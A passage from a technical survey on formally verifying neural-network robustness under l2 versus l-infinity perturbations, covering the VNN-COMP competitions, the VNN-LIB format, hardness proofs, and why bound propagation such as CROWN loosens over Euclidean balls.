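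Programming effort can't explain why the gap has lasted until 2026. Two people wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second that year, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It includes zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on GPUs, and it scored 2,278.6 points in the main track against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. If two people can write a verifier this good so quickly, adding an ℓ2 input set to an existing one should be a small job, and the hard part is finding a bound tight enough to be worth adding.

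### The shared format

Since 2021, competitors have read their problems from files in a shared language called VNN-LIB. Each file lists the conditions a counterexample must satisfy, so the property holds if no input satisfies them all. The competition rules list "adversarial robustness over multiple hyper-boxes" as one kind of property a file can contain, but they don't rule out other shapes.

Sources disagree about what the first version of the language allowed. Ladner and colleagues say that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints and that version 2.0 added nonlinear operations. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) state in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. The accounts may differ because version 1.0 had no formal syntax. Each developer wrote a separate parser, and the parsers accepted different files. A proposer who wanted every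 tool to read a file was therefore safest using plain bounds on each input, whatever the language officially permitted.

Some proposers needed conditions that the format didn't offer, so they built them into the network. The ml4acopf benchmark checks whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect physical limits. These limits involve squares, sines and cosines, so the proposers added layers that compute how far each prediction violates them, and the file only has to bound the result. SAT ReLU restricts its inputs the same way. They range from 0 to 1, but only the values 0 and 1 should count, so the network has an extra output that is positive whenever an input lies strictly between them. The file requires that output to be at most zero.

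The same device would work for a Euclidean ball. One could add the output

r(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

then give the verifier the box of radius ρ as its input set, and require r(x) ≤ ρ² of any counterexample. Every verifier that can handle squares could then read the problem. The weakness is that a typical verifier would compute the range of each neuron over the whole box, so it would begin with a problem as hard as the ℓ∞ one at the same radius. Still, the device was available from the start, which suggests that the old format discouraged ℓ2 benchmarks more than it prevented them.

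Version 2.0 removes the need for it. Its grammar includes multiplication, so the ball can go straight into the file. Here is the two-pixel example as a query, without the opening line that gives the version of the language:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (<= (+ (* (- X[0,0] 0.5) (- X[0,0] 0.5))
               (* (- X[0,1] 0.5) (- X[0,1] 0.5)))
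            0.01))

(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(- X[0,0] 0.5)` is the first pixel minus 0.5. The first assertion keeps the input within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) in ℓ2 distance, since 0.1² = 0.01. The second requires class A's score to be no higher than class B's. No input meets both conditions, because the margin over this ball is never below 0.1, so a verifier should report that the query has no solution and the classifier is robust. Replacing the first assertion with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 on each pixel gives the ℓ∞ problem, which has the solution (0.4, 0.6). For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 ball takes one assertion with 3,072 squared terms, and the ℓ∞ box takes 6,144 linear inequalities.

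The type `real` matters more for a ball than for a box. It lets the verifier treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. If the query declares a floating-point type instead, the squares and their sum are also subject to rounding. A box avoids this because checking it only requires comparing each input with a constant. For a linear function, the worst input in a ball lies on the surface, where rounding can push a point outside. Since 2026 the organisers have accepted no violation of the input condition, so a developer would have to place counterexamples very slightly inside the ball.

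VNN-LIB 2.0 can express an ℓ2 ball, but that doesn't guarantee that any tool can solve the query. The release, announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), included definitions of subsets of the language, so that a verifier can support only some of them and report which. A tool for linear constraints can therefore follow the standard and still reject every ℓ2 query. In the 2026 competition, developers handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a tool met something it didn't recognise. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions, so nobody needed to support nonlinear input constraints to do well there.

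α,β-CROWN had the top score on each of the six benchmarks in the smaller extended track, including the four that exist only in version 2.0. These scores are relative to the best tool, however, so they don't tell us how many instances it solved.

A benchmark needs only one vote from a participating team to be scored, and in both years every benchmark got one. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, and its faculty adviser, Huan Zhang, is a co-author of the November 2026 paper on ℓ2 verification. Yet the team has apparently not submitted an ℓ2 benchmark.

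Neither competition report gives a reason. One possible reason is that a benchmark on which few tools could score would make a poor contest. If so, the lack of benchmarks and the lack of tools reinforce each other, because developers have little reason to support ℓ2 while no benchmark awards points for it, and proposers have little reason to write an ℓ2 benchmark while few tools support it. This explanation is an inference, but the limits of the old format and the ways proposers worked around them are documented.

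### Other routes to an ℓ2 guarantee

Researchers who wanted ℓ2 guarantees could also get them without a general verifier, by training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant or by using randomised smoothing. In 2020, Fromherz and colleagues already treated smoothing as a separate response to adversarial examples, alongside robust training and verification. People who would otherwise have worked on ℓ2 verifiers may well have worked on Lipschitz training or smoothing instead.

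This explanation is a guess about motives, and its weakness is that neither method verifies an ordinary network that has already been trained. Smoothing gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier instead of the original, and a small Lipschitz constant usually requires new training. Anyone who had to verify an existing network without changing it would still have needed an ℓ2 verifier.

### What ℓ0 verification adds

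Work on ℓ0 perturbations gives a way to check the explanation from tools. Under ℓ0, an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by any amount within the valid range. Complete verifiers exist for this norm and have improved quickly, although it looks harder for linear solvers than ℓ2 because the set of allowed images isn't convex. When k = 1, for example, averaging two images that each change a different pixel gives an image that changes both. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) presents the latest complete ℓ0 verifier.

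Linear functions are easy to minimize under ℓ0, as they are under the other norms. The verifier computes how much each pixel could lower the function on its own and adds up the k largest amounts. In the two-pixel example, with values from 0 to 1 and one pixel allowed to change, fully darkening the first pixel lowers the margin by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and fully brightening the second lowers it by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The margin can therefore fall from 0.6 to −1.4.

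For a whole network, the difficulty is the number of ways to choose the pixels. A 28×28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. FocusBranch avoids checking them one at a time by grouping them into cases. Each case has a set S of pixels and a level l, and allows at most k − l changes outside S. The search goes as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the case by bound propagation. If the bound is positive, the case is settled.
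2. If it isn't, and S has more than l pixels, replace S with smaller sets that together contain every group of l pixels from S. For instance, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs from {1, 3, 7, 8}.
3. If S has exactly l pixels and l is less than k, add one more pixel to S in every possible way and raise the level by one.
4. If S has k pixels and the level is k, only those pixels can change. A mixed-integer solver then settles the case.

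The method is complete as long as the mixed-integer solver is. Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

These results show that researchers are working on norms other than ℓ∞, which Deng and colleagues still call the "widely studied" setting. They also fit the explanation based on tools well. Once we fix which pixels may change, the allowed inputs form a box, because each of those pixels can take any value in its range and the rest stay fixed. The ℓ0 ball is a union of a very large but finite number of these boxes, so ℓ0 verifiers can reuse existing ℓ∞ verifiers. Two earlier ℓ0 verifiers, Calzone and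 CoVerD, split the problem into boxes and passed each one to an ℓ∞ verifier. An ℓ2 ball is not a finite union of boxes, because any finite set of boxes that covers it also includes points outside it.

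## Is the ℓ2 problem harder in theory?

Exact verification of ReLU networks is intractable in the worst case under both norms. For narrower classes of functions, ℓ2 verification is provably harder for some and ℓ∞ verification for others.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one of its three conditions satisfied. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the truth values of a clause's conditions, then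 1 − ReLU(1 − y₁ − y₂ − y₃) is 1 when at least one of them holds and 0 when none does.

These inputs lie in a box, so the proof doesn't settle the ℓ2 case. For a third norm, ℓ1, Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

### A proof that works for every norm

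A newer construction covers ℓ2 as well. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, start from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The problem is to choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes. Such a choice is a clique, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. They build a network with one hidden layer and one input per colour:

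1. Give each node a whole number, picked so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
2. For each colour, add a function that equals 1 when that colour's input matches the number of one of its nodes, and drops to 0 close by. Each such spike takes three ReLUs.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function that equals 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge, and drops to 0 in the same way.

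With three colours there are six of these functions. Their sum reaches 6 if the graph has a clique and never exceeds 5 otherwise. Subtracting 5 gives a function whose maximum is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise.

Froese and colleagues then add one more input and remove all the biases, which gives a network h without changing whether the function can be positive. A ReLU network without biases satisfies h(λx) = λh(x) for every λ ≥ 0. So if h is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, whatever the norm.

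Verification can be proved hard under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by a reduction from the clique problem. The proof uses a classifier with margin c − h(x), where h is built from a graph, and takes the origin as the reference input. If the graph has no clique, the margin is at least c everywhere. If it has one, h reaches 1 at a point whose length is at most a known R, and therefore reaches at least ρ/R inside the ball of radius ρ. With c = ρ/(2R), the classifier is robust exactly when there is no clique. A verifier that was always fast on such networks, under either norm, would therefore also solve the clique problem fast.

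The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are the same when the input is a single number, and Froese and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard in this case if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Their network treats the input as a k-digit number, extracts the digits layer by layer, and uses them to choose which variables of a logical formula are true.

Shallow networks with few inputs are easier to verify. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer that solves linear programs in each region where no ReLU switches. A hundred neurons give at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 79 million with five, and 2¹⁰⁰ with a hundred or more.

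That algorithm takes polytopes as input sets. For an ℓ2 ball, one would minimise a linear function over the part of the ball inside each region. This is still a convex problem, and the same limit on the number of regions would apply. Froese and colleagues show that this kind of enumeration is close to the best possible if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

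### Choosing signs

A simpler network shows what the norm does. Let

f(x) = |w₁·x| + … + |wₘ·x|

and let the margin be c − f(x). This is a ReLU network, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Verifying it around the origin at radius 1 means finding the maximum of f over the unit ball.

Since |t| is the larger of t and −t, we can replace each term by sᵢwᵢ·x and maximise over the signs sᵢ = ±1 as well as over x. The order of the two maximisations doesn't matter, so fix the signs first. What remains is a linear function of x, and its maximum is the dual norm of its coefficients:

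maximum over the ℓ2 ball = largest value of ‖s₁w₁ + … + sₘwₘ‖₂ over all signs

maximum over the ℓ∞ ball = largest value of ‖s₁w₁ + … + sₘwₘ‖₁ over all signs

For example, let w₁ = (3, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2). Adding them with equal signs gives (4, 3), and adding them with opposite signs gives (2, −1), up to an overall change of sign. The vector (4, 3) has the larger ℓ2 norm and the larger ℓ1 norm, so the maximum is its ℓ2 norm, 5, over the ℓ2 ball and its ℓ1 norm, 7, over the ℓ∞ ball.

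There are 2ᵐ ways to choose signs for m vectors, and both problems are NP-hard because max-cut is a special case of each. Max-cut is the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each node gets a vector wᵢ with one coordinate per edge, which is 1 if the node is at one end of the edge, −1 if it is at the other, and 0 otherwise. Choosing a sign for each vector splits the nodes into two groups. In the signed sum, an edge's coordinate is ±2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't. With q edges between the groups, the ℓ1 norm is 2q and the ℓ2 norm is 2√q, so the signs that maximize either norm give the best split.

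For the ℓ1 ball, by contrast, the dual norm is ℓ∞, so we can pick the best signs for each coordinate separately. This amounts to evaluating f at the ball's vertices, where one input is ±1 and the others are 0. In the example, the values of f at the vertices are 4 and 3, so the maximum is 4. With n inputs, there are only 2n vertices to check.

### Convex networks favour ℓ∞

The function f is convex, and for convex networks ℓ2 has been proved harder in one sense. A convex function reaches its maximum over an ℓ∞ box at a corner. With d inputs the box has 2ᵈ corners, however many neurons the network has, so a network with five inputs needs only 32 evaluations.

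The ℓ2 ball has no corners, and Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that no comparable method exists for ℓ2, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Their theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, which for a convex ReLU network without biases equals the network's maximum over the unit ball. Under the same assumption, any exact algorithm must take time that grows as a power of the problem's size, with an exponent that rises in proportion to d, the number of inputs. The best known algorithms check on the order of mᵈ⁻¹ candidates for m hidden neurons, or about 100 million for 100 neurons and five inputs.

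The proof depends on the ℓ2 ball being round. It encodes the clique problem with two inputs per colour and represents each node as a point on a circle. A circle has room for any number of these points, whereas the two-dimensional ℓ∞ ball is a square, with only four corners. Researchers posed the question at a conference in 2025, and several groups answered it independently the next year. A pipeline of AI agents produced one of the proofs.

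This advantage of ℓ∞ has little practical value for image classifiers, since 2⁷⁸⁴ corners are no easier to check than the regions of a ball. It also disappears for general ReLU networks, where Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is equally hard in this sense under every ℓp norm. Finally, the advantage applies only to exact answers. For convex networks with one hidden layer, algorithms can approximate the ℓ2 maximum to within any fixed percentage in time exponential in d but polynomial in the number of neurons. Such an estimate is often enough for verification.

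### Quadratic functions favour ℓ2

For quadratic functions, by contrast, the ℓ2 problem is easier than the ℓ∞ problem. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around the origin, the maximum of xᵀAx is ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix A, or zero if no eigenvalue is positive. Standard software computes this maximum quickly even for large matrices.

Max-cut is a special case of the same problem over a box. Let xᵀAx be the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges of a graph. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the box from −1 to 1 at a corner, where each coordinate is 1 or −1. These signs split the vertices into two groups, and each edge between the groups contributes 4. The best split of a triangle cuts two edges, so the maximum is 8. The maximum over the unit ball is 3, the largest eigenvalue of A.

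A verifier also needs a linear term, because the reference input is rarely the origin. The problem over the ℓ2 ball is still easy with this term. It becomes a trust-region problem, which *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) notes can be solved exactly by semidefinite programming.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study ℓ∞ robustness for classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. Checking robustness exactly is easy at degree 1, where the classifier is linear, but NP-hard at degree 2, so they give an approximate check. With high probability, their algorithm either proves that no adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ radius δ, or finds one within Cδ√(log n), where n is the number of inputs and C is a constant. It first solves a semidefinite relaxation.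 If no relaxed solution changes the classifier's answer, no real input within δ does either. Otherwise, it randomly rounds the relaxed solution to a real input, which may be farther than δ from the original, by up to a factor of C√(log n). For a CIFAR-10 image, √(log n) is about 2.8. Getting a much smaller factor would require a better approximation algorithm for a combinatorial problem than researchers have found despite much study.

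The difficulty with ℓ∞ carries over to training. If some degree-2 polynomial classifies every example correctly, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good one. Awasthi and colleagues show that learning a *robust* one under ℓ∞ is computationally hard unless its guaranteed radius is allowed to be smaller. They note that their learning method works for any ℓp norm with a suitable robustness check. For ℓ2, a trust-region solver can do this check up to numerical precision, so the method should keep essentially the full radius.

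Verification under ℓ2 is also tractable for some smooth networks. Dvijotham and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer, an activation such as the sigmoid, and a radius below ν/(2L), where ν is the length of the gradient at the reference input and L limits how fast the gradient can change. They find the exact worst input by repeatedly computing the gradient and moving to the point on the ball's surface that lies in its direction from the centre. At half the permitted radius, the error bound shrinks to a third of its previous value with every step. They also show that verifying sigmoid networks under ℓ∞ is NP-hard, but that proof doesn't restrict the radius in the same way, so the two results don't compare the norms on equal terms.

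### The same matrix under different norms

Even a single linear layer can be easy or hard, depending on how we measure its input and its output. The p→q norm of a matrix W is the largest ℓq norm of Wx over the ℓp unit ball. In this table, s is a vector of signs, and the example matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) used above:

| Norm | What it equals | Example | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
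| 2→2 | Largest singular value | 3.62 | Easy |
| ∞→∞ | Largest ℓ1 norm of a row | 4 | Easy |
| 2→∞ | Largest ℓ2 norm of a row | 3.16 | Easy |
| ∞→2 | Largest ‖Ws‖₂ | 5 | NP-hard |
| ∞→1 | Largest ‖Ws‖₁ | 7 | NP-hard |
| 2→1 | Largest ‖Wᵀs‖₂ | 5 | NP-hard |

Hard cases occur with both kinds of input ball, since the 2→1 and ∞→1 norms are the two sign-choice problems. Many methods need only the easy norms. A verifier finds the range of each first-layer neuron using the row norms that determine the 2→∞ or ∞→∞ norm, and many Lipschitz methods multiply 2→2 norms across layers. Bounding the Euclidean length of a layer's output over a box would instead involve the ∞→2 norm, which is hard to compute.

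Complexity theory alone therefore doesn't explain why ℓ2 verification lags. The difficulty depends on the class of functions and on which quantities a method computes, and ordinary ReLU networks are hard to verify under both norms. NP-hardness also hasn't prevented progress under ℓ∞. Katz and colleagues verified ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, but their solver could leave many of those ReLUs unsplit. In practice, much depends on a verifier's bounds, which may be much tighter for one shape of input set than for another.

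## Why does bound propagation loosen under ℓ2?

Bound propagation handles a network's linear layers well under either norm. It loosens under ℓ2 because of the ReLUs, which it bounds over separate intervals without accounting for the perturbation budget that the neurons share.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, state the rules for ℓ∞ balls. If μ holds the midpoints of the intervals and r their half-widths, a linear layer turns them into

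μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

For an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, the dual norm gives tighter bounds at the first layer. The half-width for a neuron with weights w is ρ‖w‖₂ instead of ρ‖w‖₁. After that, the method propagates only intervals and makes no further use of the ball's shape.

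A small network from the SDP-CROWN paper by Chiu and colleagues shows how much this loosens the bound. It has two inputs, with reference input (1, 1) and radius 1. The first layer only swaps the inputs, and its ReLUs change nothing because neither input falls below zero. The next two neurons have preactivations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the output is minus the sum of their ReLUs, or −|x₁ − x₂|. Its minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.414 over the ball and −2 over the box.

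Interval propagation gives −4 in both cases. Each input runs from 0 to 2 under either norm, so each difference runs from −2 to 2, each ReLU from 0 to 2, and their sum from 0 to 4. This method bounds the two ReLUs independently, although one of them is always zero. For the ball, it also includes the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, which is in the box but outside the ball.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) also notes that interval bounds can be very loose. Gowal and colleagues got good results with interval bounds by training networks to keep them tight. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this training cut the share of test images without a proof from 78.2% to 68.0%. It doesn't help verify a network that somebody else has already trained.

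### CROWN and α-CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds the output by linear functions of the input. To find a lower bound on c·f(x), it goes through four steps:

1. Find an interval [l, u] for each preactivation. For a first-layer neuron the exact interval is w·x̂ + b ± ρ‖w‖, with the dual norm of w.
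2. Replace each ReLU by an upper and a lower line that hold on its interval. A stable neuron is already linear there. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Start from the output and work backwards. Where a ReLU has a positive coefficient, substitute its lower line, and where it has a negative one, its upper line. Then substitute the linear layer below and repeat, until only a linear function g·x + h of the input remains.
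4. Minimise that function over the input set. The result is g·x̂ + h − ρ‖g‖, again with the dual norm.

To get the intervals for deeper layers, CROWN treats each neuron in turn as the output and runs steps 2 to 4 on the layers below it.

Bound propagation therefore uses the norm in two places, the first-layer intervals and the final step. The steps between them follow the same rules for a box and a ball. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) attributes the final step to Hölder's inequality, which extends the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to every ℓp norm, and notes that ℓ∞ is the most common case. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading tool, describes only boxes as input sets.

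CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's choice raised the average certified radius by 21% on an MNIST network and by 26% on a CIFAR-10 network, and the gains were the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The comparison could not reveal a weakness specific to ℓ2, because both methods bound each ReLU over an interval. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to bound a network of over 10,000 neurons.

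α-CROWN, which comes from *Fast and Complete* (2020), adjusts the α values by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof. It can also tune the intervals of the hidden layers together with the output bound. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that the result can then be tighter than that of a typical linear programming verifier.

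In the two-input example, CROWN treats x₁ − x₂ as a linear function of the input with coefficients (1, −1), so the dual norm gives a range of ±√2 over the ball and ±2 over the box. Over the ball, the upper line for each ReLU is half its preactivation plus 0.707. The two preactivation terms cancel, which leaves a bound of −1.414.

| Method | Lower bound over the ball | Lower bound over the box |
|---|---|---|
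| Interval propagation | −4 | −4 |
| Linear bounds on intervals from interval propagation | −2 | −2 |
| CROWN | −1.414 | −2 |
| True minimum | −1.414 | −2 |

Chiu and colleagues report −2 for bound propagation over this ball because they take the intervals from interval propagation to keep the example simple. With CROWN's own intervals, the bound is exact under both norms. The example is easy because both unstable neurons depend on the same direction in the input space, and one interval is enough to describe a single direction.

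### Where the ball is lost

The bounds loosen in step 2, once several unstable neurons depend on different directions. The upper line meets the ReLU only at l and u. Between them it is too high, with the largest error, −lu/(u − l), at z = 0. For the interval from −1 to 1, that error is 0.5. If the preactivations fill a box, all the neurons can reach the ends of their intervals together, where the upper lines are exact. In a ball, pushing one neuron to the end of its interval forces the others back towards the middle of theirs, where the error is largest.

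The lines have to hold on the smallest box around the set of possible preactivation vectors. In their later paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues call the resulting error geometric loss and calculate how far such a box can extend. Suppose the preactivations fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes d₁, …, dₙ lie along the coordinate axes. The corners of the box are ‖d‖₂/‖d‖∞ times as far from the centre as the farthest point of the ellipsoid. This ratio is √n when the half-axes are equal, but only about 1.4 when one half-axis is 1 and 99 are 0.1. The loss is therefore much smaller for a set that is long in one direction and thin in the rest.

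### A worked example

Take a single layer of ReLUs with a minus sign in front,

f(x) = −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ))

over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the true minimum is −√n, which f reaches when every xᵢ is 1/√n. CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Each xᵢ can run from −1 to 1, so every neuron is unstable.
2. The upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + 1)/2.
3. Every ReLU has the coefficient −1, so each one takes its upper line. This gives f(x) ≥ −(x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 − n/2.
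4. The coefficients are n copies of −1/2, and their ℓ2 norm is √n/2. The bound over the ball is −n/2 − √n/2 = −(n + √n)/2.

The bound is too low by a factor of (√n + 1)/2, which grows with the number of inputs:

| n | True minimum over the ball | CROWN's bound over the ball | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.414 | −1.707 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −10 | −55 | 5.5 |
| 784 (MNIST) | −28 | −406 | 14.5 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | −55.4 | −1,563.7 | 28.2 |

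Over the ℓ∞ box of radius 1, the intervals and lines are the same, and only the last step differs. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is n/2, so the bound is −n. The true minimum is also −n, at the corner where every xᵢ is 1, so the relaxation is exact.

α-CROWN can't improve the bound over the ball, because α belongs to the lower lines and this calculation uses none of them. A function with coefficients of both signs loses less. If m of the ReLUs have coefficient −1 and the others +1, the best α for the positive ones is 0, which costs nothing here, and the factor becomes (√m + 1)/2.

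How loose the bound is also depends on how many neurons are unstable. If n stays at 3,072 but the reference value of most inputs is moved to 5, their neurons are always active, and the true minimum is 55.4 below the value at the reference input. CROWN's lower bound is 70.2 below that value with 30 unstable neurons and 203.4 below it with 300. A larger radius usually makes more neurons unstable, so a bound that is tight at a small radius can loosen quickly as the radius grows.

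In the SDP-CROWN paper, Chiu and colleagues prove a different factor, √n, which applies to the constant h of the linear bound, not the final result. In the example, ReLU(xᵢ) exceeds xᵢ/2 by |xᵢ|/2. The constant has to cover the sum of these excesses, ‖x‖₁/2, which can reach n/2 on the box but only √n/2 on the ball. CROWN uses −n/2 where −√n/2 would be enough, so its constant is √n times too large in magnitude. The slopes' contribution in step 4, −√n/2, was already right for the ball. With the better constant, the total is −√n, which is the exact answer.

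Their general result covers any weighted sum of ReLUs around the origin. Bound propagation's constant is −ρ times the ℓ1 norm of the negative entries of g, but for an ℓ2 ball, the ℓ2 norm of those entries is enough. Using the ℓ2 norm improves the constant by at most a factor of √n, and doesn't improve it if g has only one negative entry.

### Optimal for boxes

CROWN's choice of lines has a strong justification when the preactivations fill a box. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a whole family of verifiers, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, as ways of solving one relaxed problem more or less exactly. For each unstable ReLU with output y, the problem keeps three inequalities:

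y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they define a triangle in the plane of z and y. Salman and colleagues prove that if a layer's preactivations range over a box, these triangles describe the layer's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of preactivations and outputs, so no convex relaxation of that layer alone can be tighter. They also prove that verifiers that solve the corresponding dual problem have the same limit, which they call a convex relaxation barrier.

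α-CROWN makes full use of the triangles within a layer. For any weighted sum of ReLUs over a box, some choice of α gives a linear bound whose minimum equals the true one, as the affine-image paper points out.

The result applies to one layer at a time, so it doesn't guarantee tight bounds for a whole network, even under ℓ∞. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the relaxed problem exactly. On a normally trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, the exact solution left 65.7% of test images without a proof of robustness. The faster, approximate solution left 75.9% without one, while the PGD attack succeeded on only 20.4%.

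The framework also applies to an ℓ2 ball, since it only requires a convex input set, but its proof of optimality assumes that the preactivations fill a box. Suppose two neurons have preactivations between −1 and 1, and consider the point where both preactivations are 0 and both outputs are 0.5. Over the box, this point is halfway between two achievable cases, preactivations (1, 1) with outputs (1, 1) and preactivations (−1, −1) with outputs (0, 0), so any convex relaxation must include it. The unit ball contains neither of those corners. Over the ball, the tightest convex relaxation limits the sum of the two outputs at that point to 0.707, while the triangle relaxation still allows a sum of 1.

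Solving the relaxed problem exactly therefore doesn't help in the worked example. The answer is still −(n + √n)/2, even with all three sides of every triangle and the exact ball as the input set. Salman and colleagues list the box first among possible sources of looseness, because it discards correlations between neurons in the same layer.

### ℓ∞ has the same problem in some networks

The SDP-CROWN paper uses this optimality to explain why bound propagation is tight under ℓ∞, but the explanation is only partial because an ℓ∞ ball of inputs doesn't always produce a box of preactivations.

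Rotating the two-input version of the worked example by 45 degrees makes the preactivations (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Rotation doesn't change the ball, so under ℓ2 the minimum is still −1.414 and the bound −1.707. Over the ℓ∞ box of radius 1, the minimum is now −1.414 too, but CROWN's bound is −2.121. The bound is looser for the box than for the ball here because the box becomes a diamond in the space of preactivations, and CROWN encloses that diamond in a larger box.

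Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which suit box bounds better under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. Each neuron in such a layer depends on a small patch of the image. If two neurons' patches don't overlap, both neurons can reach their extremes at the same input under ℓ∞, so a box describes their joint range exactly. Under ℓ2, the patches share one perturbation budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the other. The two neurons generally can't reach their extremes together, which makes the box loose.

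For instance, suppose we divide a 32×32 image into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels and give each patch one neuron whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1. If every preactivation is zero at the reference input and the output is minus the sum of the ReLUs, this is the worked example with n = 64. CROWN's lower bound is exact under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 it is 4.5 times as far below zero as the true minimum. Real convolutional layers have overlapping patches and many neurons per patch, so this factor will differ, but most pairs of neurons in the first layer still take their inputs from separate parts of the image.

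### Tighter bounds on single neurons

It is possible to get past the barrier while still treating neurons one at a time. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, did so by relating a neuron's output to all of its inputs instead of just its preactivation. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input runs from −1 to 1. The triangle gives

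y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

while their relaxation gives both y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1. At the input (1, −1) the triangle allows an output of 1, but the new inequalities allow only 0, the correct value.

They prove that their inequalities give the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron whose inputs range over a box. There can be exponentially many of these, but an algorithm can find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version verified more images than any method limited to the triangles could.

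This improvement also assumes a box, here around the neuron's inputs. In the worked example, each neuron has a single input, so the new inequalities reduce to the triangle relaxation and the bound stays at −(n + √n)/2.

### Multi-norm zonotopes

Multi-norm zonotopes, which Bonaert and colleagues developed for transformers, keep the ball for longer. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly onto another, which isn't true of boxes, as *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains. Besides the independent variables ε of an ordinary zonotope, a multi-norm zonotope has a group of variables φ that share an ℓ2 budget:

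x = c + Aφ + Bε, with ‖φ‖₂ ≤ 1 and each εⱼ between −1 and 1

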